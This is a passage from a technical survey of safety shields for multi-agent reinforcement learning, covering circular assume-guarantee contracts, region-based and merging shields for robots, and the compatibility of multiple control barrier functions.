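The same failure is well known in program verification. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) reduces it to two components that can do anything and one property that both are supposed to guarantee. If each component is allowed to assume the property, it trivially guarantees it, but the two together can still violate it.

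Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, describe a sound form of circular reasoning in which each component has to keep its promise at a given step only if the others kept theirs at all earlier steps. No promise can then be the first to fail. The ring road fits this pattern because whether a gap closes in the next step depends only on cars that are still undamaged now. The z/p game does not fit, because agent 1 can safely choose p only if agent 2 keeps its promise in the same step. If both choose p, both promises fail at once, so Abadi and Lamport's argument from the first broken promise doesn't help.

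Sound circular reasoning can often be rewritten as a chain, and Namjoshi and Trefler show how to translate proofs of either kind into the other. On the ring road, each car could promise to keep its gap within the limits unless a collision has already happened somewhere. Every car can keep this weaker promise without relying on the others, and together the promises rule out a first collision. No such rewriting works for the z/p game while both agents can still choose p, because the combined shields are unsafe.

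Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, found the same problem in computer networks, where each router chooses its best route from those its neighbours offer. If an operator checks one router at a time and assumes that its neighbours' final routes match their descriptions, the check can pass even when those descriptions leave out routes that the network settles on. Describing the routes at each point in time fixes this, because a router computes its next route from its neighbours' previous ones. The resulting tool verified a network of 2,000 routers in under two and a half minutes, whereas a check of the whole network at once timed out after two hours on 80 routers.

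Timing also matters in a recent proposal for language models. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, give each agent in a panel a shield that checks its reasoning steps against formal constraints. If none of the candidate steps passes, the agent abstains. The designer has to show three things:

- Each agent's assumption implies its guarantee.
- The guarantees together imply all the assumptions.
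- The guarantees together imply the global requirement.

The z/p game satisfies all three conditions if every assumption and every guarantee is "(p, p) does not occur", so the conditions are not enough on their own. Zhang and colleagues add an induction over synchronized rounds, which makes the conditions sufficient if each agent relies only on what the others did in earlier rounds. They present the framework as a system design with guarantees for the checked decisions and do not claim a complete proof.

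Maier proves that any test of a circle of promises that examines the components one at a time will either accept some unsafe combination or reject some safe one. The theorem concerns fixed components and fixed promises, and Namjoshi and Trefler avoid this limitation with a circular rule that lets the prover add further assertions. For shields, which the designer has yet to compute, the theorem is at least a reason to check the agents together.

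### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues call a list of promises, one per agent, a contract, and they certify or reject it as a whole. Each promise is a temporal safety rule about facts assigned to that agent, such as "holder 1 never leaves its plate". A program translates the rule into an automaton that follows the run and enters a bad state as soon as the promise can no longer be kept.

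The program then builds the product of the system and all the promise automata. A product state x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ) consists of the system state s and the current state qᵢ of each automaton. The program deletes states as it would to compute a winning region, but with a stricter test. A state x stays in the set W of remaining states only if no automaton is in a bad state and some non-empty rectangular set R = R¹ × … × Rⁿ of joint actions satisfies Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every a in R.

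A single joint action counts as a rectangular set, with one action per agent, so requiring rectangles deletes no more states than the ordinary procedure would. It affects only how many choices the agents have in the remaining states. In each of these states, the program selects one suitable rectangle, preferring those with more individual actions, and agent i's shield permits the actions in Rⁱ.

Adalat and colleagues certify a contract if it meets two conditions:

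- The promises together imply the shared requirement.
- The initial product state survives the deletion.

A contract fails the first condition if its promises are too weak, and the second if the agents cannot keep all of them from the start.

The z/p game shows how this repairs the circular rule. Both agents again promise that (p, p) never happens. All three safe states remain, but (p, p) leads to a bad state, so no suitable rectangle contains it. Each of the largest suitable rectangles lets one agent choose either action and restricts the other to z, and a fixed tie-breaking rule selects one of them. To make sure that agent 1 gets the free choice, the designer can use the single promise that agent 2 always chooses z, which leaves {z, p} × {z} as the largest suitable rectangle.

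By the soundness theorem, agents that follow a certified contract's shields keep every promise and meet the shared requirement forever. The system starts in a surviving state. If each agent takes an action from its own part of the rectangle, the joint action lies in the rectangle, so every possible next state also survives. By induction, the system never leaves the surviving set. No automaton is in a bad state there, so every promise holds, and by the first condition so does the shared requirement. The agents also never run out of actions, because every surviving state has a non-empty rectangle.

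This proof does not rely on the other agents keeping their promises, because the deletion procedure has already tested every combination of actions that the shields permit. The method is therefore sound for agents that act at the same moment, where the argument from earlier steps does not apply.

The chosen rectangle depends on the full product state, parts of which an agent may be unable to see. To run the shields without communication, each agent must therefore also be able to work out its own permitted actions, though not necessarily the others', from the contract in force and its own history of observations. The certification algorithm tests only the two conditions above, so the designer has to establish this one separately.

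### Holding a door for the runner

Adalat and colleagues illustrate the method with Pressure Plate, a game for two holders and a runner on a 7-by-4 grid. The runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door is open only while its holder stands on the matching pressure plate. The safety requirement is that, until the team reaches the goal, whenever the runner is in or beyond either door, there must be an open route back to the near side of that door.

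The runner cannot guarantee this alone. Once it has gone through, the holder may step off the plate and shut the door behind it. A shield that has to work whatever the holders do must therefore keep the runner out of both doors. The ordinary shields in the experiments used this rule, which is safe but prevents the runner from ever reaching the goal.

The certified contract contains three promises:

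- Holder 0 does not abandon its plate before the team reaches the goal.
- Holder 1 does not abandon its plate before the team reaches the goal.
- The runner always keeps a route back.

Suppose holder 0 is on its plate and the runner stands in front of the open door. If the holder steps away, its promise automaton enters a bad state, so no suitable rectangle contains that move, and the holder's shield permits only actions that keep it on the plate. The door stays open in every remaining joint action, so the rectangle can also include the runner's move forward. Because the procedure checks both choices together, it covers the case where the runner enters just as the holder leaves.

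This contract doesn't need circular reasoning, because a holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, and only the runner relies on other agents. The ordered rule would therefore work as well, with the holders first and the runner last. So although Pressure Plate is evidence that promises are useful, the z/p game is the better test of certifying mutual promises. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, also use contracts in a game with plates and gates, but their contracts guarantee a probability of completing the task and are not safety shields.

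### Six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments, including the three whose chosen requirements admit no local shields without promises:

| Environment | Safety requirement | Local shields without promises | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every gap stays within its limits | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | no train gets into a deadlock | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
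| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to collect food fails | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector | every agent's reserved route stays clear | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always get back | no | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | unloaded robots make way for requested shelves | no | 1,369 | 16 |

In Connector, each agent has to reach a target across a grid, and a teammate can block the agent's reserved route by entering it. The agent can't force the teammate to leave, so the teammate needs to promise to stay off the route until the agent has reached its target. In RWARE, the simulated warehouse with the blocking robot, none of the 16 certified contracts is stricter than the original requirement. Splitting the requirement among the robots and letting each shield rely on the others was enough.

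These results apply only to the chosen requirements, not to the environments in general. Local shields might be able to enforce a weaker rule for the warehouse without relying on any promises.

Local shields can also exist but be of little use. In the foraging task, two agents must collect an item that neither can lift alone, and an attempt fails unless both load in the same step. A shield that must be safe against everything the partner might do can never permit loading. Shields that rely on promises can permit it, but only through a rectangle in which loading is the only permitted action for both agents. If either had an alternative, the other's attempt could fail.

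For this reason, Adalat and colleagues certify a library of contracts before training instead of simply selecting the one that permits the most actions. During training, a program tries different contracts and favours those that have recently brought the team more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under one certified contract and the soundness theorem applies to it. The agents have to agree on each new contract, but they don't need to communicate during an episode.

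In the environments where ordinary local shields could be used, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a team with a central controller and a central shield. Each setting had only three training runs, so small differences mean little. The comparison is also better evidence about the shields than about the search for contracts, because the program considered just two contracts in Pressure Plate and elsewhere tried only short rules built from facts the designers had defined, such as whether a robot gives way. If no certified contract permits the best safe behaviour, the agents cannot learn it.

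Certifying all promises at once also loses much of the speed that made local shields attractive. Under the ordered rule, a designer can compute each shield using only one agent's small view of the system. The contract product combines the full state of the system with the states of every promise automaton, and the program has to solve a new product for each contract that passes the first condition. Adalat and colleagues used a platoon of three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and gaps below 20 metres. For the three-car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, the product would be at least as large as the platoon's full state space, and the central computation on that space was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

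## Robots moving between regions: shields that hand agents over

Certifying every guarantee at once requires a model of the whole team. A designer can keep the models smaller by dividing the floor into regions and having one shield supervise whichever agents are in each region. The shields then have to agree whenever an agent crosses from one region to another.

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) proposed this design, which they call factored shielding, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In their running example, robots in a corridor of six cells can move left, move right or stay put, and they must not collide. The left shield guards cells 1 to 3 and the right shield guards cells 4 to 6. To prevent collisions, a shield for three cells needs to distinguish only 2³ = 8 patterns of occupied cells. A corridor of 60 cells could use 20 copies of this shield, whereas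 a central shield would have to distinguish 2⁶⁰ patterns.

### The three phases of a step

In each step the robots propose actions, and a program processes the proposals in three phases:

1. It assigns each robot to the shield that guards its cell. If the proposed move crosses a border, it assigns the robot to both shields for that step. The old shield receives a request to leave and the new shield a request to join.
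2. Each shield checks the joint action of all the robots assigned to it and replaces unsafe actions with a default action. In the corridor the default is to stay put.
3. The program reconciles the answers. A crossing goes ahead only if the old shield has approved the departure and the new shield has approved the arrival. Otherwise the robot takes the default action.

In the third phase, both shields must respond before any robot moves, so the method does not suit robots that cannot communicate. Brorholt and colleagues do not consider such shields truly independent.

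### Two collisions at the border

Suppose robot A is in cell 3, robot B in cell 4 and robot C in cell 5. A wants to stay, while B and C each want to move one cell to the left. Suppose also that the right shield assumes every departure it approves will go ahead:

| Robot | Proposed move | Left shield | Right shield | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay in 3 | approves | not involved | stay in 3 |
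| B | 4 to 3 | refuses the arrival | approves the departure | stay in 4 |
| C | 5 to 4 | not involved | approves | move to 4 |

B and C collide in cell 4. The right shield approved C's move on the assumption that B would leave the cell, but the program then kept B there. As with replacing shields in series, a later correction invalidated an earlier check.

The second collision happens even though the shields approve every move. Now only A and B are in the corridor, and each is moving into the other's cell. The left shield lets B into cell 3 because A is leaving it, and the right shield lets A into cell 4 because B is leaving it. The robots collide on the way. Neither shield records two robots in one cell, so a check of positions after each step would miss the collision. The central shield that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build for the same corridor prevents the swap by listing "right, left"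 as an unsafe joint action for neighbouring robots that face each other.

Barring robots from entering a cell while its occupant is still waiting to cross a border prevents both collisions. In the first case, C must stay in cell 5 until B has left cell 4. In the second, each shield refuses the arriving robot because the departing one might have to stay. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues state the rule for C's situation and say that the designer can encode it in the game used to compute the right shield.

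Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, call the forbidden move a following conflict, which occurs when one agent enters a cell that another occupied one step earlier. They point out that forbidding following also forbids swaps and cycles, in which several agents each move into the next one's cell. The shields need this rule only for robots crossing a border. Inside a region, a single shield decides all the moves, so it can let one robot follow another.

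The rule causes delays. If B and C want to move left and cells 1 to 3 are empty, a central shield lets them move together, and C reaches cell 3 after two steps. With two shields, C has to wait one step for B to cross, so it arrives after three steps.

On a two-dimensional floor the delay can last indefinitely. Suppose four regions meet at a corner, each region has a robot in its corner cell, and each robot is trying to move into the next one's cell. A central shield could let all four move at once, but the four region shields refuse every arrival, so the robots stay where they are until one of them proposes a different action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that such cycles meet the condition for a deadlock. Both parts of a shield's guarantee still hold, because the robots are safe and always have a permitted action.

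### The conditions behind the correctness argument

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue that the system is safe by considering three cases. If no robot crosses a border, every shield keeps its own region safe. If both shields approve a crossing, the robot causes no violation in either region. If the new region's shield refuses, the robot stays in the old region, where it cannot harm the other robots because the old region's shield has already allowed for a refusal.

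The last case depends on the default action being safe wherever the program can impose it, and on each shield accounting for refused departures. The argument leaves out the reverse case, in which the new shield approves an arrival and the old one refuses the departure. This is harmless for collisions, because the robot never arrives, but it matters if a rule requires a robot to be present. Suppose the left region must always contain a robot to hold a door open. Its shield lets the only robot leave because a replacement is about to join, but the right shield refuses the replacement's departure, which leaves the left region empty.

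A single condition covers all these cases. Let Wᵢ be the winning region of shield i, computed as if its borders were closed. Suppose a joint action includes a set C of crossings. Shield i may approve it only if, for every subset K of C, every possible next state lies in Wᵢ when only the crossings in K go ahead and the other robots take the default action.

The system is safe because each shield has already checked every combination of crossings that can survive reconciliation, so every region's state stays in its winning region. The system also does not block, because each shield can refuse all crossings and choose a joint action that is safe with closed borders. Computing Wᵢ with closed borders loses no winning states, since a neighbour may always refuse a robot. Each region must therefore be able to keep its current occupants safe indefinitely, much as the fence around a robot's field of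 view let it stay inside the visible square.

The proof also assumes that the system is safe whenever each region is safe. A rule that requires an empty cell between any two robots violates this assumption. Robots in cells 3 and 4 would break the rule, but the left and right shields each monitor only one of them. The designer would need regions that overlap, or a stricter rule for the border cells, such as never letting robots occupy both at once.

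Each shield can also supervise only a limited number of robots, because the designer fixes the size of its joint actions in advance. Departing robots must count towards this limit until they have left. Otherwise, the shield could accept new robots too early and have to supervise more than its model includes.

### Vehicles that cannot stop

Suppose B is a vehicle that always moves at least one cell per step. It is in cell 4, heading left, when the left shield refuses its arrival. The program commands B to stay there, but B cannot stop, so it enters cell 3 and hits A. The refusal comes too late for any way of reconciling the shields' answers to prevent the collision.

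If the vehicle can brake, the designer can make braking the default and have the vehicle request entry earlier. Suppose it can lower its speed by one in each step before it moves. At speed 2 in cell 5, it can brake to speed 1, move to cell 4 and then stop. At speed 2 in cell 4, the same manoeuvre takes it across the border into cell 3, so the right shield must never let it reach cell 4 at speed 2. The shield must also keep cell 4 free while the vehicle waits for an answer in cell 5, because the vehicle will stop in cell 4 if it is refused. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a backup policy that halts the agent avoids obstacles only if it starts far enough from them.

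Braking can also endanger other robots. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) give an example with three robots. The middle one is about to hit an obstacle, so their program makes it brake, but then the robot on its right would run into it and must brake too. The third can carry on. To handle such chains, the program repeatedly simulates what happens if every robot brakes from the next state onwards, switches any robot that would not come to rest safely to its backup policy, and checks the new combination. If this process stalls, it switches every robot to its backup policy. They prove that this keeps the robots safe indefinitely from suitable starting states, provided the dynamics are deterministic. Factored shields reconcile their outputs only once per step, so each shield must account for these knock-on effects before approving an action.

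Aircraft cannot stop or reverse, but they can circle. In *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues study vehicles that move at constant speed and have a minimum turning radius. Each vehicle reserves a disc large enough for its tightest circle plus a safety margin. It can hold the disc still at any time by turning as sharply as possible. The vehicles cannot collide as long as their discs do not overlap, so circling can serve as the default action. A region then needs room for one disc per vehicle. A narrow corridor lacks that room, so a region shield for aircraft there would have an empty winning region.

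Pallottino and colleagues proved that their traffic rules are safe for any number of vehicles. They could not prove that the vehicles eventually reach their destinations under the conditions they proposed, so they relied on many random simulations instead.

### What the 2021 experiments found

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested pairs of agents on four grid maps. Each factored shield covered a block of 3 × 3 cells. The agents learned with CQ-learning, a method that takes other agents into account only where conflicts are likely. Neither central nor factored shields allowed any collisions. The agents usually needed slightly more steps with factored shields:

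| Map | Shortest possible | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 18 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays at the borders may explain the worse policies. Such delays are consistent with the extra steps, but the large gap in reward on the MIT map must also have another cause, since the agents there took only about one and a half more steps.

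They also tried to prevent collisions without a shield by raising the penalty for them. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others, no penalty guaranteed zero collisions. On two of the maps the agents avoided the penalty by giving up on their targets.

On these maps the tool could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. The comparison with factored shields also used only two agents, because CQ-learning did not scale further. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested four agents in an environment of moving particles, with positions rounded to multiples of 0.1 and shields covering blocks of 5 × 5 positions. During 20,000 training episodes, agents without a shield collided about 207 times in a task where their paths crossed and about 14,419 times in one where they started opposite each other. Agents with factored shields never collided in either task. Rewards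 were similar in the first task, but unshielded agents earned more in the second.

All the shields in these experiments took less than two minutes to compute. The reduction in computation depends on how crowded the regions are. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields bring no significant gain unless very few agents ever interact, because a shield that must supervise many agents at once is as hard to compute as a central shield for the same number of agents.

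### Shields that merge when agents meet

Delays arise at borders because each shield monitors only its own side. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces fixed borders with shields that merge and split as agents move. Every agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close, the program groups them and computes one shield for the group. This shield accounts for all their moves, so it can let one agent follow another. When the agents separate, the shield splits again.

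If all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield is a central shield and requires as much computation as one. Xiao and colleagues keep the computation manageable by solving the safety game for only k steps ahead. They state that the agents are safe at every time step, because a new shield takes over before the old one expires, but the new shield may have no safe action available.

Brorholt and colleagues object that a k-step lookahead does not guarantee safety permanently. Suppose a vehicle can change its speed by at most one per step and then moves that many cells. It is travelling at speed 2 with five free cells between it and a wall. A two-step lookahead allows it to accelerate, because it can move three cells at speed 3, then slow to 2 and move the last two cells without crashing. But the vehicle is now at the wall and its next speed must be at least 1, so it crashes on the third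 step. A three-step lookahead would have forbidden the acceleration.

The guarantee becomes permanent if every lookahead must end in a state the agents can hold forever, such as standing still at a safe distance from each other. If a later computation fails, the agents can then complete the last manoeuvre that passed the check. Zhang and colleagues use this condition in their simulations. The agents also have to merge early enough for a joint shield to prevent a collision. Two vehicles driving towards each other may each be safe when considered alone even though it is already too late for both to brake, and computing a joint shield then will not prevent the crash.

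The experiments fit this analysis. On grid maps with four agents, both dynamic and factored shields prevented all collisions, and agents reached their targets in fewer steps with dynamic shields than with factored ones. In a particle environment with momentum, Xiao and colleagues added a brake action and gave the shields the true dynamics. Groups of 4, 8 and 12 shielded agents had no collisions in testing, while groups of 12 trained with collision penalties alone averaged between about 27 and 44 collisions.

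Another experiment removed the brake and replaced the true dynamics with a model learned from 300,000 trial runs. The safety rate, based on how many steps involved a collision, stayed above 90% but no longer reached 100%. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment cannot show which one reduced safety more. Either change undermines the guarantee, since agents without a brake may have no safe default, and a shield with a wrong model may incorrectly predict where an action leads.

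### Crossing regions without knowing the exact position

Region shields can also help a single agent that does not know exactly where it is. The 2025 method of Carr and colleagues splits a large model of such an agent and its environment into submodels. Their example is a maze of 8 × 8 cells with five traps. The agent has four possible starting points and observes only whether its cell is ordinary, a trap or the target. Each move takes it one cell or, with probability 0.1, two. The agent therefore tracks the set of cells it could be in, called its belief support. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of cells, so dividing the maze into four quadrants makes each shield much easier to compute.

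Each submodel contains its own core states and every state the agent can reach from them in one step. It treats any of these states that lie outside the quadrant as end points that the agent never leaves. The quadrant's shield can therefore forbid a step into a trap just across the border, but it leaves everything after the crossing to the next shield. While the agent runs, the program divides the agent's belief support among the submodels and permits only the actions that all the shields permit.

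Carr and colleagues require the submodels to satisfy three conditions:

- Every state of the full model is a core state of at least one submodel.
- Every possible starting state is also a starting state of each submodel that has it as a core state.
- The sets tracked by the submodels together always equal the set that a tracker for the full model would produce.

The third condition means the trackers must coordinate at the borders. When the agent may have crossed into a quadrant, that quadrant's tracker must add the cells where the agent could have arrived.

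Under these conditions the combined shield is safe, but it may block, as with the shared pump. Regions can cause blocking in two ways.

In the first, every move from a cell just across the border might end in a trap, though the cell itself is not one. The near shield treats the cell as a safe end point and lets the agent enter, and the far shield then has no action to permit. The designer can prevent this by trimming across borders, which means treating an entry cell as unsafe unless it lies in the next shield's winning region, and repeating the computation until no region changes. Carr and colleagues do part of this. If a quadrant contains no starting point, they compute its shield for the states from which the agent could enter. A shield that keeps the agent safe starting from any of those states always has an action to permit when the agent arrives.

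The second kind of blocking comes from uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows only that it is in one of two cells on either side of a border. In the left cell only "up" is safe, and in the right cell only "down" is. Each shield permits only the action that is safe on its own side, so no action is permitted by both. A central shield would have kept the agent from becoming uncertain in this way, but neither quadrant's shield checks both cells together.

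The experiments covered four kinds of environment. Each computation had a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours:

| Environment | States, full model | Time, one shield | Time, shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | over the limit | 1,605 s |
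| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 4,601 s |

In Evade the agent flees from a faster robot, and in Intercept it tries to catch one. Both need 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. By their state counts, shielding in parts let Carr and colleagues handle a model about five times larger, which is less than the two orders of magnitude in environment size that they describe. The largest model for which they computed a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest of known size that they shielded in parts had 49,235. They also shielded a version of Evade whose full model was too large to build, so the true factor may be higher.

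Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. Agents with a single shield or a shield split into parts had none. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with the single shield, 75% with the split shield, and 25% without a shield. After training, 95% of runs succeeded with either kind of shield.

Carr and colleagues chose the quadrants by hand, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did their blocks. They suggest that a program could instead divide the states into groups with few transitions between groups. The shields would then have fewer crossings to coordinate.

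## Continuous control: several barrier functions acting on the same inputs

The shields described so far work with a finite list of actions. To use them on robots that move continuously, designers first divided positions into cells. Control engineers often avoid this division by using a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is allowed to be. The function limits the inputs at each moment much as a shield limits actions, so several barrier functions acting on the same inputs can conflict, as shields can.

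### How a barrier function limits the input

The standard model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, u is the list of control inputs, f(x) describes how the state changes without control, and g(x) describes the effect of the inputs. Let ḣ be the rate at which h changes. The barrier function permits an input only if

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant, the gain. This lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this rule never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

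Suppose a consumer draws one unit of water per second from a tank while a pump adds u units per second. If the tank must not run dry, h is the water level x. The rule becomes u − 1 ≥ −αx, or u ≥ 1 − αx. With a gain of α = 0.5, the pump may stay off at level 2 and must add at least half a unit per second at level 1. At level 0, it must replace everything the consumer draws.

In this model, each barrier function gives a linear inequality on the input, c(x) + d(x)·u ≥ 0. The control direction d(x) measures how strongly each input raises h, and c(x) is the sum of the other terms. For the tank, d = 1 and c = αx − 1.

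A safety filter takes the input that an ordinary controller or a learned policy proposes and solves a quadratic program to find the closest input that satisfies all these inequalities. The filter is therefore a replacing shield that intersects all the permission sets before it picks a substitute, and it blocks if their intersection is empty.

The inequalities are also stricter than safety requires. At level 1 the tank would stay safe during a short pause in pumping, but the filter doesn't allow one. Two barrier functions can conflict even when a joint controller exists, as can shields with a safety margin. Raising the gain makes the filter intervene later and can remove such conflicts.

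### The compatibility test

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a set of inequalities compatible at a state if some input satisfies all of them. They use a test for inputs without bounds. The inequalities cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0 are compatible exactly when every choice of weights λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfies the following condition:

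if Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0, then Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0.

The condition is necessary because any input that satisfies all the inequalities also satisfies their weighted sum. If the control directions cancel, u disappears from the sum, which leaves Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0. The converse follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If no input satisfies them all, some weighted sum of them reduces to a contradiction such as −1 ≥ 0. The requirements with positive weights in that sum are the ones that conflict.

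Barrier functions are always compatible if their directions cannot cancel. Two with non-zero directions can conflict only if they push the input in exactly opposite directions. Three can conflict even if every pair is compatible, for example when their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, so testing pairs is not enough.

Like the one-step test for finite systems, this test must succeed at every state the filter is meant to cover. Continuous-time systems have a further requirement that finite systems do not: the filter's output must change smoothly enough with the state.

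### Two draining tanks and one reversible pump

Suppose two tanks each lose one unit of water per second, and a reversible pump moves u units per second from tank 2 to tank 1. A negative u moves water the other way. The levels x₁ and x₂ then change at the rates

dx₁/dt = u − 1 and dx₂/dt = −u − 1,

and both must stay at or above zero.

Either tank is easy to protect alone. Setting u = 1 keeps x₁ constant, and setting u = −1 keeps x₂ constant. With the levels as barrier functions and the same gain α for both, the two inequalities are

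u ≥ 1 − αx₁ and u ≤ αx₂ − 1.

The same u can satisfy both constraints only if 1 − αx₁ ≤ αx₂ − 1, which means α(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 2. The compatibility test gives the same condition. The control directions are 1 and −1, so they cancel when the weights are equal, and the remaining terms add up to a multiple of α(x₁ + x₂) − 2.

The pump only moves water between the tanks, so the total falls by two units per second whatever u is. If both tanks start at level 3 and the gain is 1, the total drops from 6 to 2 in two seconds, and after that no input satisfies both inequalities. A gain of 10 postpones the conflict to 2.9 seconds, but no gain can postpone it beyond three seconds, when the total reaches zero.

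Here, as with the shared pump, the requirements themselves conflict, because no controller can keep both tanks from running dry. At the start the inequalities still allow every u from −2 to 2, so the filter gives no early warning that a tank will run dry.

### Limits on outputs with independent control directions

Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict cannot occur in an important class of systems. The systems they consider have as many outputs as inputs. Each output yᵢ is a quantity, such as a height or an angle, that must stay between a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ, so it has two barrier functions, yᵢ − Lᵢ and Uᵢ − yᵢ.

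An input may affect an output only indirectly. A pump changes the rate at which a level rises, but an engine changes a car's acceleration, which is the second derivative of its position. The relative degree of an output is the number of times one must differentiate it before an input appears. For an output of relative degree 2, the filter can impose

ÿ + 2ẏ + (y − L) ≥ 0.

This is the barrier rule applied twice with a gain of 1. It keeps ẏ + (y − L) from becoming negative, which keeps y from falling below L. Both ẏ + (y − L) and y − L must be non-negative at the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that is already heading for the limit too fast.

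Let bᵢ be the vector that describes how the inputs affect the first derivative of yᵢ in which they appear. The outputs have a vector relative degree if the matrix B with rows b₁, …, bₘ is invertible. In that case the control directions are independent of one another. Cohen and colleagues write each pair of inequalities in the form

−kᵢ(yᵢ − Lᵢ) ≤ aᵢ + bᵢ·u ≤ kᵢ(Uᵢ − yᵢ),

where kᵢ is a positive gain and aᵢ collects the terms without u.

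The compatibility test now always succeeds. The lower limit on yᵢ contributes the direction bᵢ, and the upper limit contributes −bᵢ. Since the vectors bᵢ are linearly independent, a weighted sum of these directions is zero only if the two limits on each output have the same weight λᵢ. The terms aᵢ then cancel too, leaving Σ λᵢkᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), which cannot be negative because every upper limit is above its lower limit.

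This also follows more directly from the invertibility of B. For each output, aᵢ + bᵢ·u must lie in an interval of width kᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ). Whatever value we choose in each interval, some input u produces all the chosen values at once, because B is invertible.

The theorem does not cover the draining tanks because they have two outputs and only one input. No choice of u can raise one level without lowering the other.

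### From compatibility to a guarantee

Even if the filter can find an input at every state, the equation of motion might have no solution, or several, if that input jumps or changes infinitely fast as the state changes. Cohen and colleagues rule this out by proving that the filter is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, the change in the input is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. The upper and lower limits on an output can't both restrict the input at once, since they are a positive distance apart. The inequalities that do restrict it have independent directions, so the filter is locally Lipschitz by a known theorem on quadratic programs. This property and compatibility together ensure that every output stays within its limits forever if the system starts in the admissible set.

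They also find a version of the filter that needs no optimization while the system runs, which matters because aerospace rules often prohibit optimizers in the control loop. This version computes aᵢ + bᵢ·u for the proposed input, moves each value that lies outside its interval to the nearest endpoint, and uses the inverse of B to find the input that produces the corrected values. It solves the quadratic program exactly if that program measures the distance between inputs by their effect on the outputs.

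### Why independent directions generalize separate actuators

If every output has its own actuator, B is a diagonal matrix, and the controller can keep each output within its limits independently of the others. This is the separate-controls condition from the product theorem. If B is invertible but not diagonal, an actuator may affect several outputs, but the actuators together can still steer each output without disturbing the rest.

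In the tanks with the spill, for example, pump 1 also fills tank 2, so the rows of B are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and B is invertible. To raise tank 1 alone, the controller runs pump 1 and makes pump 2 remove the same amount from tank 2. Pump 2 must therefore be able to run backwards, so that it can remove water much as the drain did in the repaired system. One program must also set both pumps, and the separate local shields had no such program.

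Whether a system has independent directions can depend on which outputs the designer chooses. Cohen and colleagues consider a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two inputs, total thrust and a turning moment. Height and tilt have a vector relative degree as long as the drone tilts less than 90 degrees, but height and horizontal position do not. Only the thrust appears in the second derivatives of height and horizontal position, so their directions are parallel.

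To confine the drone to a rectangle anyway, they apply the filter to a simpler model whose inputs are the horizontal and vertical accelerations. A second controller then tilts the real drone to produce the accelerations the filter chose. In their simulation, the drone stayed inside the rectangle, even near the corners, where two limits applied at once. But the guarantee now also depends on the second controller producing those accelerations accurately enough.

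### A corner that bounded inputs cannot handle

Cohen and colleagues state that their results don't account for bounds on the inputs. In their proof, they first choose the values aᵢ + bᵢ·u and then compute the input that produces them, which may be larger than any actuator can deliver. For example, the vertical component of the drone's thrust is proportional to the cosine of its tilt, so the thrust needed for a given vertical acceleration grows without limit as the tilt approaches 90 degrees.

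*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) shows how input bounds can create a conflict between independent directions. In its example, a vehicle moves in a plane towards a corner where two walls meet, and each of the two components of its acceleration must lie between −1 and 1. When the corner is a right angle, the vehicle is a quarter of a unit from the tip, moving straight towards it at speed 1.

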